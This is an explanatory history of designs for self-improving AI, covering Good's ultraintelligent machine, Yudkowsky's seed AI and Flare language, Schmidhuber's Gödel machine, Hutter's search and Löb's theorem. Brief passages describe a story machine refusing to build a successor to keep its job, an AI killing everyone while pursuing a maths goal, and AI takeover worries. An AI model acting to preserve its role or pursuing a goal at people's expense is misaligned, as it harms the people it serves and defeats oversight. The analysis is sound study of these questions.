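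He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or 100 million pounds. But even a tiny chance of success would justify spending that much. The break-even chance is the cost divided by the value:

10^−3 Keynes ÷ 10^6 Keynes = 10^−9

That is one in a billion, but the calculation counts only the benefit. Good wrote that the machine's value might be positive or negative, since it might make the human race redundant. If harm and benefit are equally likely and equally large, the expected value is zero and the spending isn't justified.

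The sum he thought he could raise would also have been far too small. At the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound, it came to $280 million, enough for 28 million artificial neurons at ten dollars each. That is about one for every 360 neurons in his estimate for a whole brain. Good saw that even this sum might be hard to get "without first building the machine". He expected progress in stages, with people and computers working closely together on problems such as chess. He thought their results might attract large grants by about 1980. He expected that nobody would design the machine itself until "many people have talked big, and others have built small". In the 1962 essay, he had guessed that the whole thing would happen in 1978.

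### Ingenuity or size

Good thought that builders could make up for a poor design with more components. He wrote that a well-designed machine of perhaps 10^9 components might be taught to become ultraintelligent, and that a much more carelessly designed one of perhaps 10^13 might do equally well. He based this on the work of the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who had suggested that a very wide class of machines might behave intelligently if they had enough connections and possible states. Good gave the two figures as illustrations and did not derive them.

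At ten dollars per component, the well-designed machine would cost $10 billion and the careless one $100 trillion. Careful design would therefore save a great deal of money, but even the cheaper machine would cost about 36 times what Good expected to raise. The fault in Hebb's theory had also shown that size could not fully replace design, because without some way of suppressing neurons, a larger cortex would only have a larger single assembly.

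The trade-off also suggests how an explosion could start, although Good didn't make the connection. Suppose people build the careless machine and it discovers the good design. The same number of components would then make 10,000 machines of equal ability, or one machine 10,000 times the size of each. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 1998, when he supposed that a crude seed AI might learn to do its old work on 1% of its hardware. These gains run out once the design is efficient, and further progress would then need better principles or more components.

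### New machines and new equipment

Good's 1962 essay describes the first round of the explosion. People educate the machine, teach it how it is built, as they might teach an engineering student, and then have it design a bigger and much more economical successor. The machine would have to understand its general plan and its learning rule, but not the strengths of its trillions of synapses, because the successor could learn from scratch or be built on other principles.

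Nobody could easily read what the network had learned. In 1959, Good had proposed calling a machine's decision a judgement if its designers did not fully understand the logic that produced it. He expected such judgements from machines that learn by reinforcement. Unlike a seed AI, a machine that only designs successors would not have to read its own workings.

Good did allow for self-improvement, in answer to an objection. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". In 1962 he had written that it could do so "by becoming larger". Both replies describe adding hardware. The machine would also change as it learned, but its learning rule would stay the same. Good declined to guess what principles later machines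 would use. Some of them could be programs that rewrite themselves, but he didn't say so.

Later writers described the explosion as a single system improving itself. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, an online summary of the philosopher's paper, credits Good with the argument that an AI more intelligent than people would be better at designing intelligent machines, and so could improve itself. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used Good's term for a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. They started from human-level AI, while Good's 1965 argument starts from a machine that already far surpasses everyone. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which opens with Good's paragraph, Yudkowsky asked how fast a mind could grow by using its intelligence to become more intelligent.

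These writers had some basis in Good's remark about a machine that improves itself. Most of his argument also applies to seed AI, since a program that can design a better program could replace itself with it. But a self-rewriting program also has to understand the code it changes and keep working after each change. Good never discussed either requirement, because his machine could build a new machine without changing its own design.

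## Yudkowsky's designs for a program that rewrites itself

Unlike Good, Yudkowsky had to explain how a program could understand and change its own code, and he spent several years working out what parts it would need. *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998, rewritten in 2000) described the program itself. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999–2000) described the tools and simpler programs that would come before it. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) developed the theory, and *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) covered the program's goals. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* around 2002 and published it in 2007, in a collection that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited.

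These are all design documents, and nobody ever ran the program they describe. Most of its parts were in the design from the start. The table of contents in Yudkowsky's notice *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998) lists sections on modules for particular subjects, a model of the world that joins them, memory, adaptive code, and goals.

### Modules that represent, notice, understand and invent

The basic unit of the design was the "domain module", or "domdule", which handles one subject, such as chess or stock prices. In his plan of 1999, Yudkowsky gave each module the four abilities from his scheme for what it means to understand something. One of his examples was cash-flow analysis, and some made-up figures show how the abilities differ:

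| Ability | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Represent | Holds data that mirrors the subject | The firm has 6,000, owes 8,000 in wages on the 1st and expects 9,000 from a customer on the 10th |
| Notice | Attaches simple facts to the data | The balance is −2,000 from the 1st to the 10th |
| Understand | Connects the facts with causes and goals | The firm wants to avoid an overdraft, and the order of payments causes one |
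| Invent | Starts from a goal and designs something that meets it | Pay the wages on the 11th |

A programmer adapting the system to cash flow would write only the data structures and detection routines, labeling them in a standard way. Shared modules for cause and effect, goals and planning would do the reasoning. The program could also carry over skills from other subjects. If it could already look for anomalies elsewhere, it could learn to look for them in a firm's accounts with a little practice.

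New subjects are easy to add in this arrangement only because the shared modules handle the difficult parts. A general module for cause and effect would itself have been a major achievement in AI research. Yudkowsky also doubted that early modules would fit together automatically. He expected any two to work together only if the author of at least one knew about the other.

Yudkowsky took part of this idea from David Marr, a British scientist who had modelled human vision as a series of steps. The steps extract increasingly complex features from an image, going from flat pixels through an intermediate "2½-D" stage to solid objects. In June 1999, he credited Marr with inventing domain modules in advance, but wrote that a seed AI needed "2.5D code".

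### A visual cortex for code

The module for code mattered most for self-improvement. Yudkowsky called it a "codic cortex", after the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. People have no such region for source code. In the plan, Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to build a picture one pixel at a time.

In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he intended the analogy with the visual cortex to be exact. The visual cortex detects a knife's edge before the person thinks about what the knife is for. In the same way, the codic cortex would detect features of code before the rest of the program considered the code's purpose. The codic cortex would not write code or turn goals into designs.

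Yudkowsky suggested that the program could learn what each line of code does by running it on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. Suppose a line divides the total of a list of numbers by the length of the list. The tests would show that it fails on an empty list, and that its result otherwise always lies between the smallest and largest numbers. The program can detect these features without knowing what an average is, and it would form that concept afterwards from many such features. It would need the concept before it could imagine a different piece of code that does the same job.

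Yudkowsky argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no chess cortex, because it examined each board without noticing patterns that recurred across the boards in its search. Kasparov had none either, since he relied on his visual cortex and powerful concepts. Yudkowsky thought an optimizing compiler does some of what a codic cortex would do. The cortex would be useless on its own, and he meant it to supply material to a larger system that forms concepts.

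Human programmers soon lose track of how each line contributes to the whole. Yudkowsky expected an AI with a codic cortex to see all the code at once, within the limits of its working memory. During the same month's discussion of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, another participant proposed increasing that memory beyond the five to seven items a person can hold in mind. The participant also suggested a library of code generators and an evolutionary search for new components.

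The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, a later critique, begins with a story about a programmer who produced thousands of working lines a day until he learned about DO-loops, which make a computer repeat an instruction without the programmer writing it out each time. The story suggests that a good idea can be worth more than great skill with code. A codic cortex would provide the skill, but the ideas would have to come from the concepts and thoughts above it, which were much less well specified.

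### A goal that does not depend on fixed rules

A program that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite its goals. The 1998 version of the design had a section on "interim goal systems" and another called "No Asimov Laws", after the rules that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots. At the time, Yudkowsky wanted the program to look for correct answers rather than answers its programmers had chosen. Billy Brown, a participant in the same mailing-list discussions, agreed that no group of people could impose lasting artificial constraints on such a complex self-modifying system.

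By 2001, Yudkowsky had a more definite outcome in mind, which he called "Friendly AI", meaning systems that benefit people and do not harm them. He still rejected a list of rules for every situation. He imagined a country where people argue fiercely over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties ultimately want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, so an AI in charge of traffic should choose whichever side causes fewer accidents. If it learns that driving on the left causes 40 accidents a year and driving on the right causes 50, it chooses the left. If better evidence reverses the figures, it switches to the right without anyone editing its goal, whereas an AI with a built-in rule to drive on the left would stay on the left.

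The example is easy because everyone accepts the final goal and can count accidents. Yudkowsky also discussed a harder case, in which people ask an AI to solve a famous mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into computers to do so, killing everyone. He replied that the story works only because its audience can tell that the AI's action is unfriendly. People use a great deal of mental machinery to make such judgements, and an AI that fully understood this machinery might avoid the mistake. But this doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to give the AI that understanding.

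He also ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a safeguard would fail as the AI improved. His ideal AI would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what "friendly" means. If a later researcher found a better theory of friendliness, the AI would redesign itself to follow that theory. The program would therefore have to rewrite even its goal system while keeping the same purpose.

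### Flare

Most programming languages make it awkward for a program to examine and edit itself. Yudkowsky proposed a new language, Flare, to make this easier. Flare would represent programs in XML, a format that stores data as a tree of named pieces, each of which can contain others. In an example from Singularity Institute (2001), one module describes how many hands and legs a person called Bob has. A second module adds his social status as a separate piece of data, and the first module still works without changes.

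Flare would treat code in the same way, so a programmer or another program could attach notes to any part of it. People would normally write in FlareSpeak, a more readable form that would look rather like Python.

LISP, a much older language that AI researchers often used, also represents programs and data alike, both as lists. The meaning of an item in a list often depends on its position. If a list gives Bob's hands and legs as (2, 2) and someone adds his age, 30, at the front, a program that reads the first number as the number of hands will get 30. Flare would find each number by its name, so adding the age would not cause this error.

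Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) described how an early AI could use this to change its own code:

1. A programmer declares conditions that a function must always meet, for example that it has no side effects on the rest of the program.
2. The AI reads the notes on the function to find out what it does.
3. It edits the function directly.
4. It runs the new version and catches any error that shows a broken condition.
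5. It measures the result against a set of tests attached to the function.

The procedure depends on the notes and tests that people provide, and the Institute accepted that most of code's meaning would stay implicit until an AI could work it out. The Institute wanted Flare mainly for the early stages, when an AI would not yet be able to decode machine code and its builders would otherwise have to become experts in compilers.

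Flare drew strong objections when Yudkowsky presented it to a mailing list in July 2001. Samantha Atkins wrote that she could "scarcely think of a more crippled way" to write something as sophisticated as a superintelligence. Yudkowsky told critics of XML that Flare needed a tree whose parts could carry notes, and that XML's angle-bracket text mattered only for saving files or showing them to people.

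Eugene Leitl had a more basic objection. He expected the seed of a superintelligence to be a huge number-crunching project that would run many calculations in parallel and need an enormous amount of hardware. He argued that thinking well enough to rewrite oneself would take far more computing power than playing chess or proving theorems. If he was right, a tidier representation of source code would do little to solve the main problem. The large neural networks of later decades are much more like the seed Leitl described than like a program written in Flare.

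KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) reported the launch on 24 July, with the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. The Singularity Institute hoped to write the first line of code in late August. It already thought Flare was unlikely to be ready in time for the AI project, and expected to write a prototype in Python that imitated Flare's style. The Flare Project's home page eventually listed a team of five, including Yudkowsky, but still referred to the "current proposed design".

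### From Flare to Elisson

Yudkowsky planned backwards from the seed AI to Flare, a programming language that programmers could begin writing immediately. He dated the key insight to the early hours of 28 April 1999, when he saw a path from Flare to a compiler that could optimize itself, and from there to a seed AI. Each stage was supposed to be useful to ordinary programmers, so that a software industry would grow up around it and help with the next stage.

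| Stage | What it was to add |
|---|---|
| Flare Zero | Programs and data in XML, with 50–80% of the intended functions |
| Aicore One, or "Chrystalyn" | Hand-written domain modules, with goals and simple reasoning about causes |
| Flare One | The state of a running program in XML, and support for several processors |
| Flare Two | Aicore's reasoning inside the language itself |
| Aicore Two | A new version in Flare, and a worldwide pool in which AIs share what they learn |
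| Self-optimizing compiler | Translation in both directions between Flare, other languages and machine code |
| Aicore Three | Modules that learn to connect with one another, and code that the AI can understand and improve |
| Elisson | The seed AI, with full self-understanding and the ability to invent new designs |

The order is approximate because work on Flare and Aicore could overlap. No version of Aicore got beyond the design stage, and neither did the compiler or Elisson. Flare progressed only to having a team and a partial specification.

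Aicore One would leave out the features that make a seed AI difficult. It could not alter its own architecture, adapt if that architecture changed, or learn a new subject unaided. Programmers would write its modules by hand, as functions they could understand at once. Yudkowsky still wanted some self-improvement, at least as much as in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb. He considered Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, though he later acknowledged that its results were controversial and possibly somewhat exaggerated.

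The shared pool in Aicore Two would let copies of the program use each other's discoveries. For example, a word processor might learn to offer the date whenever its user starts a diary entry, and other word processors could then download the trick. Yudkowsky worried that the AIs would find all the easy improvements in the first two days and nothing interesting afterwards. The pool would apply a lot of computing power to small changes, but each AI's intelligence would still be limited by what a single computer could support.

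Yudkowsky credited the self-optimizing compiler to Dan Clemmensen, another writer on the Singularity. A self-improving program needs code that is easy to understand and runs fast, but heavily annotated code is slow and machine code is hard to read. The compiler would remove this conflict, because an AI that could translate well between the two could keep its program in annotated Flare, run it at full speed and examine any part of it.

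Translating the machine code back is the difficult step, because the compiler has discarded names and comments. The AI would have to work out what each piece was for and invent new names, which would take much of the understanding of programs that the compiler was supposed to help it acquire. Yudkowsky hoped that by then programmers around the world would have contributed a large library of modules for this.

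Yudkowsky did not expect the earlier stages to produce a wholly new design, so Elisson had to supply the creativity. Its programmers would explain every aspect of its design to it in a form it could use, from the lowest-level code to the reasons behind the whole design. They would also give it a goal of "better thinking", which Yudkowsky defined as representing, predicting and manipulating reality better.

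Yudkowsky argued that once the program fully understood itself, invention would be only a short step away. In theory, a program can find any new design by searching through all possible designs, so he concluded that a self-modifying mind that understands search should be able to innovate in practice. But searching through all designs is impractical, because even a program of only 1,000 binary digits has 2^1000 possible versions, or about 10^301. The mind would have to know which tiny fraction was worth examining, and that knowledge is the creativity it was supposed to gain. He wrote that the builders would "add the spark of creativity" but didn't describe how.

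Yudkowsky's timetable, which he called a set of wild guesses, put the public release of Flare Zero six months to a year after the start. Aicore One would do something impressive after two or three years and have a substantial number of users after four. That left six years for everything else if the project was to finish by 2010. He chose 2010 because he feared that nanotechnology weapons would arrive first, not because he thought it the most likely date.

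In 2000, Yudkowsky replaced the whole sequence with three stages of a seed AI. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set much nearer-term targets for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. The parts would first have to work separately, then all together to produce one "choreographed" thought, in which the programmers had arranged every step in advance. He added that these milestones were unrelated to Flare, which was a tool and did not determine the AI's design. The Flare Project also dropped the 1999 stages and sorted the language's features into new levels unrelated to Flare Zero, One and Two.

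### Why not build a tool?

In 1998, Brown asked why anyone should build a seed AI at all. He thought it extremely dangerous to create a conscious being that improved itself, and he believed that its builders would first have to solve the problem of consciousness with only human abilities. He proposed using much of Yudkowsky's design to build a powerful tool without consciousness, which people could use for many kinds of problem, including writing better AIs. The tool would improve more slowly than a seed AI, but people could have it much sooner. They might then be able to enhance human intelligence in time to prevent an AI from taking over the world.

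Part of this objection assumes that a seed AI would have to be conscious. The 1998 design did have a section on "self-awareness and will", but a program can inspect and edit its code without having any experiences. The rest of Brown's argument does not depend on this assumption. People who use a tool to write better AIs still decide what happens next, which may not be true when a program improves itself.

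The following year, Yudkowsky described Aicore, a programming tool with limited self-improvement that was close to what Brown had asked for. It would have been useful even if nobody went on to build Elisson. Yudkowsky went further because he wanted a superhuman intelligence in time to prevent a catastrophe with nanotechnology, and he thought AI would be easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence. Neither reason makes a self-improving agent safer than Brown thought it was, because both concern which technology would come first.

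### Five levels of organization

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky set out the general theory behind these designs. He divided a mind into five levels, each of which depends on the ones below it. A program that works on code might use them like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Code | The instructions that run the AI itself |
| Sensory modalities | It detects that a loop examines every item in a list |
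| Concepts | It recognizes the loop as a kind of search |
| Thoughts | It combines concepts: "this search is slow because the list is not in order" |
| Deliberation | It connects a series of thoughts into a plan to sort the list, change the search and test the result |

The codic cortex belongs to the second level, and a human programmer would write it directly. Concepts, thoughts and deliberation would have to develop out of it. This explains why Yudkowsky did not regard Deep Blue as a simple form of the same thing. He had argued in 2000 that the higher levels can't be flexible if programmers write them directly as code.

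The theory was also an attack on what he called "physics envy", the search for one simple principle that explains intelligence. He thought this search had led AI researchers to try one idea after another, such as logic or parallel processing, and to leave out most of what a mind does. In his view, physicists are looking for an unknown bottom layer, while AI researchers already know that theirs is ones and zeroes and have to work out what to build from them.

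He took much of his argument from evolutionary biology. Suppose an eye needs five parts, and each depends on a gene that a fifth of the population carries. The chance that an individual has all five is

(1/5)^5 = 1/3,125

If sight depended on several genes that were each rare, hardly anyone would inherit them all and be able to see. Evolution can therefore build an organ with many interdependent parts only gradually. Each new part must be useful immediately and become widespread before other parts come to depend on it. A designer can plan five parts together and add them all at once.

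This is one of several advantages an AI that alters itself might have over an evolving species. Evolution built almost all of the human brain before general intelligence appeared, so intelligence played no part in the design. The crude but complete mind that Yudkowsky wanted to start from could help build the rest of itself as soon as it had any intelligence. It could also have access to its own workings, whereas a person can remember a birthday party but not how the brain stored the memory. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky added that an AI could acquire more hardware, and that its transistors would switch much faster than neurons can fire.

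These advantages are real, but an AI could use most of them only if it was already a good designer. To add five new parts at once, it would have to predict how they would work together. Access to its own code would help little if it could not understand the code. People have far more than a crude general intelligence, yet they had not managed to design a mind. A program less able than its designers might need their help for most of its development.

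### A shrinking amount of code

Yudkowsky lowered his estimate of how much programming a seed AI would need over these years, but he never returned to the hope that a few simple principles would be enough. In 1999 he wanted an industry to write the modules. In 2002 he still warned AI researchers to assume that the problem is "always harder and deeper than it looks", even after allowing for this.

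One reader of the 2000 version wrote that Yudkowsky had found "the many hard things" to do, whereas other visionaries in AI had found one simple thing. Perhaps he was claiming only that superhuman AI would be easy once people had written an AI by hand. On that reading, self-improvement would replace little of the human work, because most of it would already be done.

Even so, he and his colleagues increasingly thought the difficulty lay outside the code. In 2001, the Singularity Institute estimated that 90% of self-improving AI, and perhaps 97%, was cognitive science and had little to do with programming languages. Around 2002, Yudkowsky wrote an essay, *So you want to be a seed AI programmer*, for people who wanted to work on the project. According to extracts in the blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, he now expected that the team would "probably, but not definitely" work in Java, an ordinary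 commercial language.

Some readers later found this choice absurd for such an ambitious project. Yudkowsky replied that he had wanted a reasonably fast, well-tested language that could use many processors and, above all, was not C++. He had also been planning a much larger program than he expected by the time he replied. He now thought that anyone who could write an AI at all could write the code parts in C, a language from the 1970s, because AI was not a coding problem.

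A seed AI could therefore be a fairly short program and still be extremely hard to create. The modules, the special language and the industry of 1999 were meant to divide the work among thousands of programmers. But if the missing part was a theory of intelligence, adding programmers would not produce it, and a smaller program would be no easier to write until someone found that theory.

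## The Gödel machine, which changes its code only after a proof

Yudkowsky's seed AI needed a way to tell good changes to its code from bad ones, and his plans for the early stages relied on tests that programmers would attach to each function. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed using proofs instead. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, named his design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 had constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, but only after it has proved from its axioms that the rewrite will be useful.

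Schmidhuber preferred proofs partly because some changes take too long to test. If a machine's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, fully testing one program would take that whole lifetime. Checking a finished proof takes very little time. His group had earlier built learners that changed themselves and then undid any change that had not been followed by faster reward, but these learners could detect a bad change only after running with it.

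### The program and its axioms

A Gödel machine runs on a computer that performs one elementary operation per step until its life ends at step T. Its memory holds a clock, inputs from outside, outputs, and the software, which Schmidhuber calls *p*. The software has two parts that share the processor. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for worthwhile changes to *p*, including changes to the proof searcher itself.

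The machine's goal is a utility function, a formula that gives every situation a number. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the total reward that the machine can expect in the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here *s* is the content of the machine's memory, *Env* is the state of the outside world, and *r(t)* is the reward at step *t*. E_μ is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities μ. The machine may have no information about μ except that it belongs to a certain set. Other goals that can be written as a formula would also work, such as doing as well as possible in the worst case.

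The searcher reasons from axioms that the builders write into the software:

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | If no jump is due, the instruction pointer goes up by 1 |
| Reward | What the machine gains and what its operations cost | The input 11 in a certain place adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | What the builders know about how the world responds | The latest input always identifies the state of the world |
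| Uncertainty and arithmetic | The usual rules of probability, numbers and text | Probabilities add up to 1 |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at step 1, including the software | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula above |

The software can contain a full description of itself because a program can include instructions for printing its own text. The description therefore doesn't have to be longer than the software.

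Yudkowsky wanted his program to learn what a line of code does by running it on many inputs. The Gödel machine's builders give it this knowledge at the start, in an exact description of its hardware and code. Its first problem solver can be very simple, but the builders still have to formalize everything relevant they know about the machine and the world.

### The theorem that permits a rewrite

The searcher produces pairs. Each pair consists of a program called *switchprog*, which would rewrite *p*, and an attempted proof that running it is worthwhile. The proof must end in a "target theorem" of this form:

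u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]

The *switchbit* is a single bit of memory. The machine runs *switchprog* if the bit is 1 and continues with *p* if it is 0. The theorem is that the machine can expect more reward if it switches at step t₁ than if it keeps its present software and continues to search. Step t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the theorem and making the switch take time.

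The sign ⊕ means "with this bit set as follows". It compares two versions of the same memory that differ in one bit, although the machine will only ever be in one of them. An ordinary "if" would not work, because logic counts "if the bit is 1, the reward is enormous" as true whenever the bit is 0.

Suppose a machine earns one unit of reward for each task it finishes. Each task takes 10 steps now and would take 5 after a rewrite, but the rewrite itself takes 100 steps.

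| Steps left | Tasks without the rewrite | Tasks with the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 ÷ 10 = 40 | (400 − 100) ÷ 5 = 60 |
| 200 | 200 ÷ 10 = 20 | (200 − 100) ÷ 5 = 20 |
| 150 | 150 ÷ 10 = 15 | (150 − 100) ÷ 5 = 10 |

The rewrite pays if the machine has more than 200 steps left. But the machine can't stop at 60 > 40, because keeping its present software also means continuing to search, and the search might find something better. It therefore needs to know how much a later rewrite could gain. Suppose its axioms imply that no program can finish a task in under 5 steps and that every rewrite takes 100. If the machine has 400 steps left and waits *w* steps before it switches, it can finish at most

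w ÷ 10 + (300 − w) ÷ 5 = 60 − w ÷ 10

tasks. This is always fewer than 60, so the proof is complete and the machine switches at once.

The proof is harder if the axioms leave open whether a task could take only 2 steps. If the searcher found such a program after another 50 steps, waiting would yield 5 + 250 ÷ 2 = 130 tasks. The machine can't justify a rewrite that ends the search unless it can show that such a discovery is unlikely enough. It could keep the searcher in the rewrite, but then it has to prove something about what its new version will do with later proofs.

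The machine doesn't always have to calculate both sides. Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the short time the rewrite takes, whatever the exact rewards. Small rewrites may be easier to justify than complete ones. In another of his examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should leave now.

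### How the machine looks for proofs

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which write proofs. This is faster than trying every possible proof in order of length, because a short program can write a long proof. A proof technique works on the current proof through six instructions:

- **get-axiom** adds an axiom to the proof.
- **apply-rule** applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems and adds the result.
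- **delete-theorem** removes a theorem to free memory.
- **set-switchprog** puts forward a piece of code as the new *switchprog*.
- **state2theorem** reads some of the machine's memory and adds what it finds as a theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555.
- **check** tests whether the last theorem is a target theorem. If it is, and there is still time before t₁, the instruction sets the *switchbit* to 1 and hands control to *switchprog*.

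None of these instructions can insert an invalid step, so the machine never needs to check a finished proof for errors. The instruction that reads memory is useful because the quickest way to learn a program's output is sometimes to run it. Reading changes some of the memory, such as the pointer to the current instruction, so the memory-reading instruction does nothing if the bits might change while the machine reads them.

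Once *switchprog* has control, it can rewrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

Most proof techniques are useless, and some never stop, so the searcher has to divide its time among them. Each technique *w* has a probability P(w) that falls with its length. If there are K possible instructions, a technique of length *l* gets K^−l. In phase *i* of the search, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^−i, each for up to 2^i × P(w) steps.

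For example, a technique with probability 1/8 gets 1 step in phase 3, 64 in phase 9 and 128 in phase 10. If it needs 100 steps to write its proof, it succeeds in phase 10. By the end of that phase, all techniques together have used at most 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 steps. In general, the search takes at most about 4 ÷ P(w) times as long as the successful technique would take alone.

That factor stays the same however hard the problem is, so Schmidhuber could show that the search has the best possible order of complexity. But the factor can be huge. A technique of 100 instructions, each chosen from a set of 10, has a probability of 10^−100, so the searcher won't start it until a phase that allows more than 10^100 steps. A computer that runs a billion steps a second performs about 3 × 10^16 in a year. After its first success, the machine can save time by reusing proof techniques that have worked.

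### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber's main result is his global optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction, then whenever the machine makes a rewrite after proving a target theorem, starting that rewrite then has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The short proof relies on the right-hand side of the target theorem, which is the value of continuing to search and already includes every rewrite that the search might find later.

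The machine therefore can't get stuck with a small improvement that rules out a larger one it would otherwise have found. By the same reasoning, if a change would speed up the solver but ruin the searcher, the improvements the searcher could no longer find count against the change.

The theorem is narrower than the phrase "globally optimal" suggests. It compares a rewrite with what the same searcher would have found from the same axioms in the time remaining, not with the best possible program. It also doesn't estimate how often the machine will find a rewrite it can prove beneficial, and the machine may never find one. Schmidhuber gives an easy case, in which the first solver needs an enormously long preparation before it acts, while pressing a lever brings a steady reward. A short proof shows that the machine should stop preparing and press the lever. He accepts that one can construct environments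 in which no target theorem is provable.

The axioms must be true as well as consistent. Suppose that in the earlier example the rewrite really takes 300 steps, but the axioms, though consistent, put it at 100. With 400 steps left, the machine proves that switching will let it finish 60 tasks instead of 40, so it switches and finishes only 20. Real hardware also makes errors, and Schmidhuber suggested that a realistic Gödel machine should treat statements about itself as true only with some probability.

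Useful changes may also be unprovable. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The machine ignores any change that it can't prove beneficial, either at all or within its time and memory. Schmidhuber replied that in such cases "humans cannot do much either". But programmers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but never proved beneficial, and many of these are improvements. A Gödel machine could run tests too, but only after proving that a test and its consequences would raise its expected reward. That proof would require axioms that connect test results with future performance.

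The machine can rewrite its utility function only if it proves that the new function is better according to the old one, so it won't adopt a bogus function that offers huge rewards. Yudkowsky wanted a program that could rewrite its goal system and keep its purpose, and the Gödel machine meets this requirement for any purpose that somebody can write as a formula. He also wanted an AI to correct a goal that its programmers had misunderstood. A Gödel machine would keep the mistaken goal, because it would judge any correction by that goal.

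The theorem also does not imply that the machine becomes more intelligent. If the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. In other cases it may expand. Schmidhuber imagined a machine with a hundred years to live that uses ten of them to build a faster computer. If it gets no reward in those ten years and its later reward is proportional to its speed, its total reward is higher if the new computer is more than 100 ÷ 90, or about 1.11, times as fast.

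### Hutter's program for every well-defined problem

The closest earlier work came from Marcus Hutter, also at IDSIA. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, described one program that solves any well-defined problem nearly as fast as the fastest program with a proof of its correctness and speed. It runs three processes at once:

1. The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs. Whenever a proof establishes that some program solves the problem within a certain time limit, it adds that program to a list.
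2. The second also gets 10%. It works out the time limits for the present input and notes which program has the lowest.
3. The third gets 80% and runs the most promising program for a fixed number of steps. If the program doesn't finish, the process doubles the number and tries again with whichever program is then the most promising.

For any program *p* whose correctness and time limit have a proof, the total time on an input *x* is at most

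5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

where t_p(x) is the time limit of *p*, and d_p and c_p do not depend on the input. Hutter could reduce the factor of 5 to slightly more than 4. (Schmidhuber's account of the result gives a factor just above 1.)

Multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows takes about 2n³ steps by the standard method. Nobody knew whether a method exists that takes about n² log n steps. If one does, and it is possible to prove that it works, then Hutter's program already multiplies large enough tables within about five times that method's time limit, even though nobody has discovered the method.

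The difficulty is the constant c_p, which covers the search for the proof. If the proof is L binary digits long, Hutter's estimate of the constant is roughly

40 × 2^(L+1) × L²

steps, multiplied by a further constant. A proof of 1,000 binary digits, the length of 125 typed characters, gives about 10^309. A user who runs the program many times pays for the search only once, because the program can remember its place in the list of proofs. Hutter hoped that better theorem provers would make the constant smaller, but conceded that it seemed to rule out using the program directly.

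Hutter's proof search is fixed and will always be this slow. The Gödel machine can rewrite its own proof search, which Schmidhuber considered its main advantage. But it has to find the first such rewrite with the searcher its builders gave it, which also has an enormous constant. The easiest remedy is to give the machine a better searcher or more knowledge at the start. Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which generally useful theorems the builders should add as axioms. The machine would not have to prove these theorems, but the more of them it needed, the more of the work its builders would have done in advance.

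Hutter also reported an observation by the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas that, although the program always gives the right answer, nobody can prove this inside the proof system it uses. The program acts on whatever the system proves, so a proof that the program is always right would imply that the system is consistent. Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

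### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved a stronger result in 1955. Write Prov(X) for "the system can prove X", and ⊢ for "proves". *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* gives the theorem for any system Σ at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) puts it in symbols:

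if Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X

The part in brackets means "if X is provable, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway, even though it seems like something any sensible system should accept about its own proofs. For example, if a system proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent system can't prove even this.

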